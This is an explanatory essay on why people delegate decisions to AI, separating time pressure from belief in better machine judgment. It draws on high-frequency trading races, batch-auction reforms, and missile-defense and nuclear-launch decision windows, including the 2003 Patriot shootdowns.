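# Speed and better judgment as two separate pressures to delegate decisions to AI

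## What separates pressure from speed and pressure from better judgment?

Delegating a decision to AI means letting an AI system's choice take effect without a person seriously checking it. Two separate pressures push people to do this. Sometimes they cannot act in time, and sometimes they have enough time but think the AI will decide better than they would.

A warship crew facing an incoming missile is under time pressure. If they cannot read the radar track, agree on what it means and order an interceptor fired before the missile arrives, either a machine decides or nobody does. The crew might well make the better decision if they had an hour. Directors considering whether to buy a competitor have months to commission reports, debate them and vote more than once. If they still let an AI pick the deal, they do so because they expect it to pick better deals.

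The missile example shows speed-driven pressure to delegate, which arises when a decision loses its value before a person can make or check it. The merger example shows judgment-driven pressure, which arises when people believe the AI decides better, even if they have all the time they need. The difference matters mostly for remedies. Anything that buys time, such as earlier warning of an attack, helps the ship's crew take the decision back, but it doesn't reduce the pressure on the directors because they already had enough time.

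### Delegation, decision windows and cautious sequencing

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that whoever delegates hands over authority and responsibility along with the work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, also links delegation to authority. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) says autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity" that may act within specific boundaries. Delegation can therefore be narrow. For example, a machine might have authority to fire only at incoming missiles.

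When an AI drafts a merger analysis for directors to debate, it is only advising them. If the directors sign whatever it proposes, they have delegated the decision to it, even if the minutes show that they formally approved its proposal.

The decision window is the time between when a decision is needed and when it would come too late to matter. For the warship, it closes when the missile hits. For the merger, it closes when the target company finds another buyer or the market moves so far that the deal no longer makes sense.

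Cautious sequencing means first delegating decisions that are low in stakes, easy to check and easy to undo, and delegating the rest only as the AI earns trust. Tomašev and colleagues define stakes, which they call criticality, as a task's importance and how bad the consequences of failure would be. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. A mathematical proof is easy to check, while open-ended research needs either a highly trusted delegate or laborious oversight. Reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. They count drafting an email as reversible, but not sending one, deleting a database or executing a trade.

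*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, has each team keep a register of what it has delegated, at which tier of autonomy, why, and with what results. It treats moving work to a lower tier as an ordinary operational step because organizations under productivity pressure tend to increase delegation without reversing it.

None of the three criteria concerns time. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, but how soon somebody has to decide is not one of them. The list includes duration, which means how long the task takes to carry out. Going by stakes and reversibility, a cautious person would delegate both the interception and the merger late, because a wrongly fired interceptor can kill people and a bad merger is very expensive to undo. A short time to decide leads people to delegate the interception early anyway, and a belief that the AI has better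 judgment can lead them to delegate the merger early too.

### A small model

Let *a* be the chance that the AI, acting alone, decides well. Let *r* be the chance that the AI and a human reviewer together decide well. Let *d(T)* be the share of the decision's value left after a review lasting time *T*, so that *d* is 1 when waiting costs nothing and near 0 once the window has closed. If the AI's own deciding time is negligible, delegating is worth *a* and reviewing is worth *r* × *d(T)*. Delegating wins when

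*a* > *r* × *d(T)*

The numbers below are invented, purely to show how the inequality behaves.

| | Interception | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, AI alone | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| *r*, AI plus reviewer | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| *d(T)*, value left after review | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| *r* × *d(T)* | 0.194 | 0.653 |
| Does delegating win? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it win with *d* set to 1? | No (0.90 against 0.97) | Yes (0.70 against 0.66) |

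Delegating is the better choice in both columns, so people's behavior alone doesn't show which pressure is at work. The two can be told apart by asking whether people would still want to delegate if the reviewer had unlimited time, which amounts to setting *d* to 1. The case for delegating the interception then disappears, because the reviewer improves the decision and only the delay made that improvement worthless. The case for delegating the merger barely changes.

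The margin by which delegating wins, *a* − *r* × *d*, equals (*a* − *r*) + *r* × (1 − *d*). The first term is the difference in judgment, and the second is the loss from delay. They are −0.07 and 0.776 for the interception, and 0.04 and about 0.007 for the merger. When both terms are positive, people feel both pressures. The unlimited-time test then shrinks the margin without reversing it, so they would still want to delegate if there were no hurry.

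By the same arithmetic, review of the interception becomes worthwhile once *d* rises above *a*/*r*, which is about 0.93. A faster interface or an earlier radar warning could in principle raise *d* that far. For the merger, *a*/*r* is 1.06, and since *d* cannot exceed 1, more time cannot make review worthwhile.

Adding a reviewer makes decisions worse when the reviewer overturns more good decisions than bad ones. Suppose the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and the reviewer fixes one in ten of its mistakes but also spoils one in ten of its good choices. The fixes add 3 points and the spoiled choices subtract 7, which gives the merger's 0.66. The better the AI is, the more selective the reviewer has to be. To avoid making decisions worse, a reviewer has to be a little over twice as likely to overturn a bad decision as a good one when the AI is right 70 percent of the time, nine times as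 likely at 90 percent, and ninety-nine times as likely at 99 percent.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a paper on when an environmental AI system should pass a case to a person, gives a similar condition for groups of cases. Sending a group to a reviewer raises accuracy over the fully automatic system only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group. The result does not account for delay, so it matches the test with *d* set to 1. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still be worth consulting on the cases where the model is weak, so good evidence for the AI's judgment across a field would not justify delegating every decision in it.

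The model's comparison is between the AI and a person who has the AI's help, not a person working alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the difference matters. A woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. An AI forecasts either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks it is badly underconfident, and that it always rains when the forecast is 60 percent and never rains when it is 40 percent. Whatever the price, letting the AI decide is at least as good as deciding without it. But at a price of 0.90 the AI will refuse the ticket even when its forecast is 60 percent, whereas she would buy it after seeing that forecast and gain 0.10. She therefore does better by delegating than by deciding alone, and better still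 by deciding for herself with the forecast. Studies in which an AI outperforms unaided people therefore do not show whether *a* exceeds *r*, which must be true for judgment-driven pressure to be well founded.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts every bad decision as equally bad. Suppose that one interception in a thousand brings down an airliner, that the harm is a thousand times the value of a successful interception, and that a reviewer would have caught every such mistake. Delegating then has an expected loss of 1 from these disasters, which outweighs its earlier advantage of 0.706. The crew should keep the decision, even though review loses four-fifths of the decision's value. For the merger, a disaster about 47 times as harmful as a good deal is beneficial would be enough to reverse the choice at the same error rate. These figures are also invented, but they show why a high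 success rate isn't enough to justify delegating decisions that can have rare but disastrous failures.

This account also leaves out rivals. In missile defense, the attacker's weapon sets *d(T)*, and the defender's review procedure has no effect on it. In a contest between firms or armies, *d(T)* depends on how fast the other side acts. If a rival automates, the value left after a careful review falls, even though the review hasn't changed. One side's delegation can therefore pressure the other to delegate for speed.

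Herrmann and colleagues drop a further assumption, that everyone agrees on what deciding well means. They assess a possible delegate by the accuracy of its beliefs, by how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and by its reach, meaning the options open to it and the situations it will get into. They prove that being willing to hand over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment of values. Handing over one kind of decision can make sense even when the delegate's values are noticeably off, if it is enough more accurate or capable than the person to compensate. Greater reach can also be a disadvantage, because a more capable delegate may get into worse situations than the person would have met. On this account, directors could reasonably let an AI choose acquisitions and still refuse to let it run the company.

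Finally, review takes money and attention, which the model treats as free. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed, which grows as unreviewed errors feed into later unreviewed actions. In an example where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the lowest-cost policy leaves 78 percent of actions unreviewed. The paper offers this as a conceptual model without estimated parameters, so the 78 percent is not evidence on its own. People in the example delegate because there is a lot to check, not because they are short of time on any single decision or think the AI has better judgment.

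### Tempo and frequency

That last reason is easy to mistake for speed. How often a decision comes up (its frequency) varies independently of how short the window for making it is (its tempo).

| | Frequent | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Trading | Missile defense |
| **Slow** | Loan approval | Corporate strategy |

Checking card payments for fraud is fast and frequent, like trading, but tempo and frequency can be separated. The Defense Science Board reported in 2016 that the American card industry's automated tools monitored more than 1,200 transactions a second and identified fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds. If only one transaction arrived each day but still had to be judged in 10 milliseconds, a person could not do it, so the pressure is one of speed. If the flow stayed the same but each transaction could wait a day, a person could judge any one of them, but more than 100 million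 would arrive in that time. The pressure would then be volume-driven, because there would be more decisions than people to review them, even though each one could wait.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It waives that review for some systems that work under an operator's supervision, engage only materiel targets, and defend bases or crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time to respond, while a saturation attack sends too many targets at once, which in practice also cuts the time available for each. The wording may have changed since, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El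 Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg report.

How often a decision is made also affects how anyone could learn what *a* and *r* are. A lender watches thousands of borrowers repay or default and can compare the AI's choices with its loan officers'. A board might make a handful of large acquisitions in a decade, each in different conditions, and it never sees how the deals it turned down would have gone. Missile defense is also rare, but engineers can fire test missiles at the system, and Department of Defense policy requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. Companies can't test acquisitions this way. Among the four cases in the table, corporate strategy is where a claim that the AI judges better is hardest to confirm, even though the argument for delegating there depends entirely on that claim.

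### Where writers already draw the line

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that people should eventually give AIs most high-stakes decisions. He gives three separate reasons: virtue, intellectual competence and speed. AIs could be more compassionate and scrupulous than people. They could get hard factual questions right. And during very rapid technological change, some threats might call for decisions faster than any human could make them.

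Most of Adelstein's case rests on better judgment, since unlimited time would remove only the speed reason. Adelstein divides judgment into competence and virtue. Competence corresponds roughly to what Herrmann and colleagues call accuracy. Virtue fits their scheme less well, because they measure an AI against the values of the person delegating, so an AI with better values than that person would count as misaligned. Adelstein wants AIs to revise their moral views through reflection, even where the results diverge from current human practice. Someone could accept that an AI reasons better about mergers and still entirely reject letting it revise its moral views in this way.

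His safeguards assume that time is available. He would give AIs big-picture planning only after they had done well on lower-stakes decisions (his example is running a company), and he wants a period in which people make the highest-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. This approach suits decisions that can wait, but it is hard to reconcile with his speed argument, since people cannot consult an AI about a threat that leaves no time to do so.

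A May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues mainly from speed. The author writes that AI can reduce the work of observing and interpreting a situation to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, so an adversary who removes the person gains a lead. The author says this is "not a blanket case for autonomy" and limits it to contests where the gap in speed between offense and defense is becoming decisive. The author wants people to stay in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel because judgment, accountability and context matter there. Planning is close to the area where Adelstein would most like AIs to take over. The piece also says that machines now outperform people at some narrow tasks, which is a claim about judgment, but the argument does not depend on it.

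Official documents separate the two pressures less consistently. Bloomberg's account of revised American targeting doctrine, carried by NDTV in June 2026 as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes an argument based purely on speed, that the pace of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The Defense Science Board's 2016 study treated rapid decision-making and the volume of data as separate problems for autonomy to solve, but it also praised autonomy for improving "the quality and speed of decisions in time-critical operations". That phrase leaves unclear whether the Board would still want the machine to decide if a commander had more time.

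## Why do trading firms race to automate, and what slows the race?

Stock trading is a good place to study speed-driven pressure because exchanges record incoming messages to a fraction of a second and economists have examined the records. High-frequency trading firms run programs that buy and sell within milliseconds (thousandths of a second) or less. One of their strategies is latency arbitrage, in which a program responds to a price change in one market by trading against prices elsewhere that have not caught up. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, describe these opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that the contest for them is mainly about speed. A person with a minute to think would make the same trade, so firms automate it to act faster, not to get better judgment.

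### How a slow quote costs money

Most exchanges use a continuous limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell a security at stated prices. Traders can add an offer, cancel one or trade against one at any moment. The exchange handles these requests one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, earning the difference, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares at $100.01 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The price of a future on the same index (a contract to buy or sell it at a later date) then jumps in Chicago, and the fund's shares are now worth $100.10. The market maker sends a cancellation for its outdated offer, called a stale quote, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If one of those orders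 arrives before the cancellation, the buyer makes 9 cents a share at the market maker's expense, which traders call sniping.

Nobody in this example has private information, but *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) showed that somebody still profits from public news. This happens because the exchange puts one message ahead of the others even when several firms react at the same moment with the same equipment. If five equally fast firms are watching, including the market maker, its cancellation arrives first one time in five, and a rival trades on the outdated quote the other four times. A market maker slower than its rivals loses almost every time. Matching their speed doesn't eliminate the losses, so the market maker charges everyone a wider spread to cover them.

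### Why firms keep paying for speed

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, sets out the 2015 paper's account of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. In an invented example, two firms compete for stale quotes worth 10 a day in total, and a faster connection costs 3 a day. If the firms are equally fast, they split the quotes. Otherwise, the faster firm takes them all.

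| Daily profit | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay slow** | You 5, rival 5 | You 0, rival 7 |
| **You buy speed** | You 7, rival 0 | You 2, rival 2 |

Suppose two trading firms compete for a prize of 10 a day and speed costs each firm 3 a day. The faster firm takes the whole prize, and equally fast firms split it. Buying speed then adds 2 to a firm's daily profit whether or not its rival buys it. Both firms therefore buy it, and each earns 2 instead of the 5 it would have earned if neither had. A third firm could still join at a profit, since a third of the prize is 3.33, but a fourth would lose money because its share would be only 2.5. The three firms would then spend 9 a day on speed to share a prize of 10.

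A firm that waits for a person to check its trades is in the same position as one that never invested in speed. It can't slow down on its own without losing profitable trades to its rivals, even if every firm would be better off slowing down together.

In their 2015 paper, Budish and his co-authors also tested whether profits shrink as firms get faster, by measuring price gaps between an S&P 500 future and a fund that tracks the same index. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from exploiting the gaps stayed constant. Aquilina and colleagues cite an estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year.

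People take roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something on a screen, so even in 2005 the typical gap closed before a person could respond. Because people had already left this trade to machines, later increases in speed took profits from slower machines rather than decisions from people. To get faster, firms paid for microwave links between financial centers, cables under the oceans, trading programs built directly into hardware, and space next to exchanges or on their roofs.

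### Timing the races

For a long time nobody could measure how much of this went on. Ordinary market data contains only the messages that change the order book, so it omits a sniper's order that arrives too late. Aquilina and colleagues made a formal legal request to the London Stock Exchange for every message about the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest listed British companies. These records include the failed attempts to snipe or cancel. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the fall of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary by the American research organization that circulated the paper.

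The researchers timed each race from the first message that succeeded to the first that failed. The average was 79 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the most common result was between 5 and 10. About 71,000 races took place each day, and they made up about a fifth of trading volume. In about 4 percent of races, small random delays inside the exchange's computers let a message that had arrived slightly later be processed first.

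The average race was worth only about £2, and in about 20 percent of races the winner would have lost money if it had closed its position a second later. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They did about 80 percent of the sniping and posted 42 percent of the quotes that got sniped, so much of the activity was a few fast firms trading against stale quotes from everyone else.

The study estimates that removing the races would lower the cost of trading by 17 percent. It gets this figure by dividing the profits from races, which came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading outside races, by the spread that investors effectively paid, which was just over 3 basis points. On a £10,000 trade, investors paid a little over £3, of which about 53 pence went toward covering the losses from sniping. The estimate comes from a model in which market makers pass the savings on to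 investors. The researchers did not observe a market before and after the races stopped.

The study's worldwide figure of about $5 billion a year is less certain, because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange to stock markets everywhere. The results also depend on what counts as a race. When attempts up to 3 milliseconds apart were counted, races made up 44 percent of trading volume in the hundred largest companies. Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, a post on a trading-technology vendor's blog, reports that the study's annual estimates rose from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion as the definition widened. Even the low estimate is a large sum, given that the races decide who makes a trade that would have happened anyway.

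Investors still gained a lot from the automation of the stock market. Aquilina and colleagues say that the move from human dealers to electronic trading clearly made trading cheaper overall. Most of the improvement appears to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds, so investors probably gained very little from the last few rounds of the race.

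Volume, as well as speed, would keep people from taking this work back. Spending one minute on each of the 71,000 daily races would take about 1,180 hours of work a day, for decisions worth £2 each.

### Making a lead of a few microseconds worthless

A lead of 5 microseconds matters only because the exchange gives the whole profit to the firm whose order arrives first. Much of the time pressure in this kind of trading comes from how exchanges process orders, not from the news that moves prices, so changing that process can remove it.

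Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all orders that arrive during the interval, ignore which came first, and trade them at a single price where supply meets demand.

Suppose the market maker's stale offer is to sell 100 shares at $100.01. Three firms see the futures price jump in Chicago, and each wants 100 shares. In a continuous market, the fastest firm buys them at $100.01. In an auction, the firms have to compete on price, and they bid $100.10, $100.09 and $100.08. At any price below $100.09, at least two firms would want the only 100 shares on offer, so the price ends up between $100.09 and $100.10. The market maker receives at least 8 cents a share more than in the continuous market, even if its cancellation never arrived. This protection depends on competition,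 because a single firm that noticed the stale offer before anyone else could still buy the shares cheaply.

Being faster still helps in a batch auction, but not much. If one firm is 100 microseconds faster than another, it benefits only when news arrives so close to the end of the interval that the faster firm makes the auction and the slower one misses it. With an auction every tenth of a second, this happens about one time in a thousand.

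Switching to periodic auctions also gives firms time to check their orders. If a firm's program spent 10 milliseconds testing each order for errors before sending it, the firm would lose nearly every race in a continuous market to firms that skip the test. With an auction every tenth of a second, it would miss the next auction only when the news arrived in the last 10 milliseconds or so, which is about one time in ten. In the earlier model, *d(T)*, the share of the decision's value left after review, rises from near 0 to about 0.9.

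A person could not use this extra time, because a tenth of a second is shorter than human reaction time. Batch auctions would therefore leave the trading to machines, but would remove the penalty on firms whose machines are more careful. People would still decide things such as which programs to run and how much money to risk.

In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim, who were promoting batching, also argued that it would make markets more stable. They wrote that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast, while batching allows for their limits. They predicted that batching would produce deeper markets that would be less prone to very brief crashes. One such crash was the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Aldridge cites research which found that high-frequency traders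 did not start that crash but made it worse. Exchanges and regulators can limit such damage in other ways, including circuit breakers that halt trading after sharp price moves and pre-trade limits that block oversized orders, but neither removes the reward for arriving first.

### Speed bumps and blockchains

A speed bump delays orders before they reach the order book, as at IEX, an American stock exchange that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. If a delay applies equally to snipers and to market makers trying to cancel, it doesn't change who arrives first. IEX's delay mainly helps offers whose prices the exchange updates to follow the wider market, because the exchange can change the price while a sniper's order is still in the delay.

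Another version slows orders that would trade against a quote but lets cancellations through at once. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) say in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that this asymmetric design can also solve the problem. The London measurements suggest that it can because a head start of 350 microseconds is more than four times the length of the average race, so a market maker that reacts about as quickly as its rivals would usually cancel in time. Unlike a batch auction, this design doesn't help a market maker that is much slower than the snipers.

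Cryptocurrency trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain, shows that dividing time into intervals isn't enough to remove the advantage of speed. Ethereum settles transactions in blocks about 12 seconds apart. Many people trade there through pools, which are programs that hold two currencies and quote a price from a formula. A pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it, so it can be out of date for a whole block while prices move on faster exchanges, and traders then buy from the pool at the old price. The trades in a block don't all clear at one auction price, and Aldridge notes that whoever assembles the block decides their order, which brings back a version of the advantage that batch auctions were supposed to remove.

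In *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the delay using four such pools and prices on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, between June and August 2026. They estimated that updating quotes every second instead of every 12 would reduce the price movement that traders can exploit by 84.5 percent. Slower updates therefore leave a pool that can't refuse orders more exposed. Longer intervals protect slow participants only if traders also have to compete on price within each one.

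### What slower trading costs

Even when batching works as intended, it delays price discovery, the process by which trading brings news into prices. A continuous market produces a new price whenever somebody trades, and other people can act on that price. In a batched market, no trades happen between auctions, so news that arrives just after one auction can't affect the price until the next. This delay is Aldridge's main objection to batching.

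Very short intervals between auctions bring back some of the race, and very long ones leave prices out of date. Adadurov and colleagues cite an estimate that markets work best with an auction every few seconds for a typical S&P 500 stock. Aldridge cites theoretical work by Du and Zhu that favors faster trading for most news. Du and Zhu found that if companies announce news on a schedule, auctions should happen about as often as the announcements. If news comes at unpredictable times, auctions should happen far more often than news does, so that traders can respond promptly.

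Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions for years, shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and switched to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge describes a study of the switch by Lee and colleagues (2026), which found that small and medium-sized companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices reflected information better, while the largest companies' prices improved only marginally. Faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more, a pattern that Budish and his co-authors had warned about.

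The Taiwanese result is strong evidence against auctions every few seconds, especially for less heavily traded shares, but it is weaker evidence about auctions every tenth of a second. With a 5-second interval, the next auction comes an average of 2.5 seconds after news arrives, compared with a twentieth of a second under the 2015 proposal. The same caution applies to a simulation by Aldridge in which continuous exchanges produced 52 percent more total benefit for traders than batch auctions. Part of the gap came from the time impatient traders spent waiting for an auction, which depends directly on the interval.

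Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, reviewed these auctions in 2019. According to Aldridge, it found that 99.9 percent of orders in them took their price from a reference set elsewhere, and that about 80 percent traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Because the auction prices came mostly from continuous markets, a small auction running beside a large continuous market may contribute little to price discovery. The review doesn't show what would happen if every exchange held auctions instead of continuous trading, because traders would then have no continuous price to copy.

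On this evidence, very short auctions seem a reasonable way to end the race in large, heavily traded stocks, which gained the least from continuous trading in Taiwan. The case is weaker for small companies. Nobody appears to have tried tenth-of-a-second auctions across a whole national stock market, so the claim that they would keep prices up to date rests mostly on theory.

### Why exchanges don't adopt the fix themselves

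An exchange could write batch auctions into its own rules. Budish, Lee and Shim asked why the large ones haven't, and their answer begins with how American exchanges make money. The same share trades on many exchanges, and regulation makes it easy for traders to find the best price among them, so competition has pushed the average trading fee down to about $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade. Exchanges also sell faster data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, and they face little competition for these because only Nasdaq can sell a place beside Nasdaq's servers. The three main American exchange groups earned an estimated $675 million to $790 million from selling speed in 2015. Assuming 10 percent growth a year, the researchers estimated $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for 2022.

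The model predicts that if one exchange switched to auctions, traders would move to it, and it could charge higher fees because it protected them from sniping. Its rivals would then copy it. Competition would push fees back down, and nobody would pay for speed anymore, so every exchange would earn less than it does now. An exchange that expects the others to follow therefore does better by not going first. The exchanges gain from a tacit understanding that leaves the race in place, even though the trading firms would all gain if they could agree to stop racing.

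A new exchange has no speed revenue to lose, but it has to recover its startup costs before rivals copy it. In an invented example, launching costs 30 and the auctions bring in 25 a year until rivals adopt them. If rivals do so after one year, the newcomer loses 5. If a regulator gives it two years of exclusivity, it makes 20. Budish, Lee and Shim recommend this kind of "push" as an alternative to forcing every exchange to switch, and calculate that a small one might be enough. Regulators have been cautious. In 2014 Mary Jo White, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US markets regulator, said she was wary of prescribing a trading speed but open to solutions that exchanges adopted themselves, including batch auctions.

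Speed revenue may not be the reason large exchanges haven't switched to batch auctions. They would also stay with continuous trading if they thought, as Aldridge does, that auctions are a poor general replacement for it. Budish helped write the proposal for batch auctions, the London study and the explanation for why exchanges resist them, so the case for the reform comes largely from one group of collaborators. One way to test the two explanations is to see whether an exchange with temporary exclusivity attracts traders once it starts holding very short auctions. It should if speed revenue is the obstacle. If slow price discovery is the obstacle, traders should stay away even when the exchange has every reason to make the auctions work.

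## How much time do missile defense and nuclear launch leave for a person?

A financial exchange can change its rules so that a lead of a few microseconds is worthless, but a ship's crew can't slow an incoming missile. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles before incoming warheads destroy them can't slow the warheads either, and has only minutes. Governments have given machines a large part in missile defense but kept the nuclear launch decision for people, so a short window doesn't by itself determine who decides.

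### Four windows

Many warships carry a fast-firing gun as their last defense against missiles. The American version, the Phalanx, finds targets with its own radar and can hit them out to roughly 1.5 kilometers. A missile skimming the waves at 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, crosses that distance in 5 seconds. One flying at 800 meters per second crosses it in less than 2. The ship's crew has longer to respond, because a radar 20 meters above the water can see a missile flying at 5 meters from about 28 kilometers away. That gives them around 90 seconds against the slower missile and 35 against the faster one.

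The Patriot is a truck-mounted American system that defends against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. Suppose its radar picks up a ballistic missile 100 kilometers away, approaching at 1.5 kilometers per second. If the interceptor has to hit it 15 kilometers out and needs 15 seconds to get there, the crew has about 40 seconds to decide whether to fire.

A boost-phase intercept destroys a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. The engines of a long-range missile burn for roughly three to five minutes. If a missile burns for 180 seconds, sensors take 60 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor in orbit averages 4 kilometers per second, the interceptor can reach missiles up to 480 kilometers away if it launches immediately. Waiting 30 seconds for a person to approve the shot cuts its reach to 360 kilometers, and waiting 60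 seconds cuts it to 240. The area an interceptor covers is proportional to the square of its reach, so the defender would need about 1.8 times as many interceptors in orbit to allow a 30-second pause and four times as many to allow a 60-second pause. A defender could give people time to approve a boost-phase shot, but it would be very expensive.

Nuclear launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take less than 15. Warning crews need some of that time to confirm the attack and reach the president, and launch crews need some to receive the order and launch their missiles. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

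| Decision | What sets the window | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's last-ditch gun | Missile crossing the last 1.5 km | 2 to 5 seconds |
| Patriot against a ballistic missile | Missile detected 100 km away | About 40 seconds |
| Boost-phase intercept from orbit | About 3 minutes of engine burn | None, unless the defender buys more interceptors |
| Nuclear launch on warning | Up to 30 minutes of flight | Under 10 minutes |

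The first three rows come from arithmetic on typical round figures, and real windows vary with the missile, the radar and the weather.

### Deciding before the attack

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone activates it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does so while a person watches and can step in. The same hardware can fall into different categories. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to complete a mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

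In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot but fires only if a crew member approves it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a crew member stops it. If the crew hesitates, as crews sometimes will with 40 seconds to decide, the system holds fire in the first mode and shoots in the second. A ship's gun with a 5-second window leaves almost no time to stop an individual shot, so the person's real decision is whether to switch the gun on.

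That decision can happen hours before an attack, which is the idea behind bounded pre-authorization. People approve in advance a narrow set of machine actions under stated conditions, and the machine acts alone inside it. Suppose a captain turns on automatic fire with four limits:

- **Threat type:** only objects flying faster than 250 meters per second and lower than 50 meters.
- **Zone:** only within 10 kilometers of the ship, on the side facing open sea.
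- **Time:** only for the next two hours.
- **Right to abort:** an officer can stop the firing at any moment.

An airliner at 4,000 meters is outside these limits, so the machine won't shoot at it even if the whole control room has mistaken it for an attacker. The captain can check the limits against charts and airline schedules without hurrying. In the earlier model, this review happens before the window opens, so none of the decision's value is lost to delay. But the captain is reviewing a rule and can't see the object that will trigger it. The rule doesn't exempt a friendly jet that comes in low and fast. An attacker who learns the limits can also stay outside them by flying at 60 meters.

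The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which contains the exemption for time-critical attacks discussed earlier, requires much the same limits. Weapons must complete an engagement within the time and area that commanders intended. A weapon that can't must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

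### Two shootdowns in 2003 and one in 1988

On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both people aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as a radar-seeking missile, and the plane's friendly-identification signal apparently wasn't working. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and fired because they thought a missile was heading for them. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software labeled the plane a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), that crew did not mean to fire. They had orders to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as it could.

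In a 2005 study, the Defense Science Board found that the Patriot system was largely automatic, that its designers had expected heavy missile attacks, and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. But in the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With these numbers, even a very accurate system can be dangerous. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, and each sortie passes a Patriot radar once. The crews would then see about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles on their screens would be friendly planes. A crew that knew only that the software was right 99.99 percent of the time would not know how unreliable its missile warnings were.

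The crews had about a minute. The Army wanted automation because time was so short, but the crews didn't use that minute to question the software because they trusted it. Giving them five minutes might have changed little unless they also had a reason to doubt what the screen showed.

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Navy's advanced Aegis combat system, was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship fired two missiles at it on the captain's orders, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that crew members had reported the plane descending toward the ship, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing. The investigators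 blamed stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected. The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire after the plane first looked like a threat.

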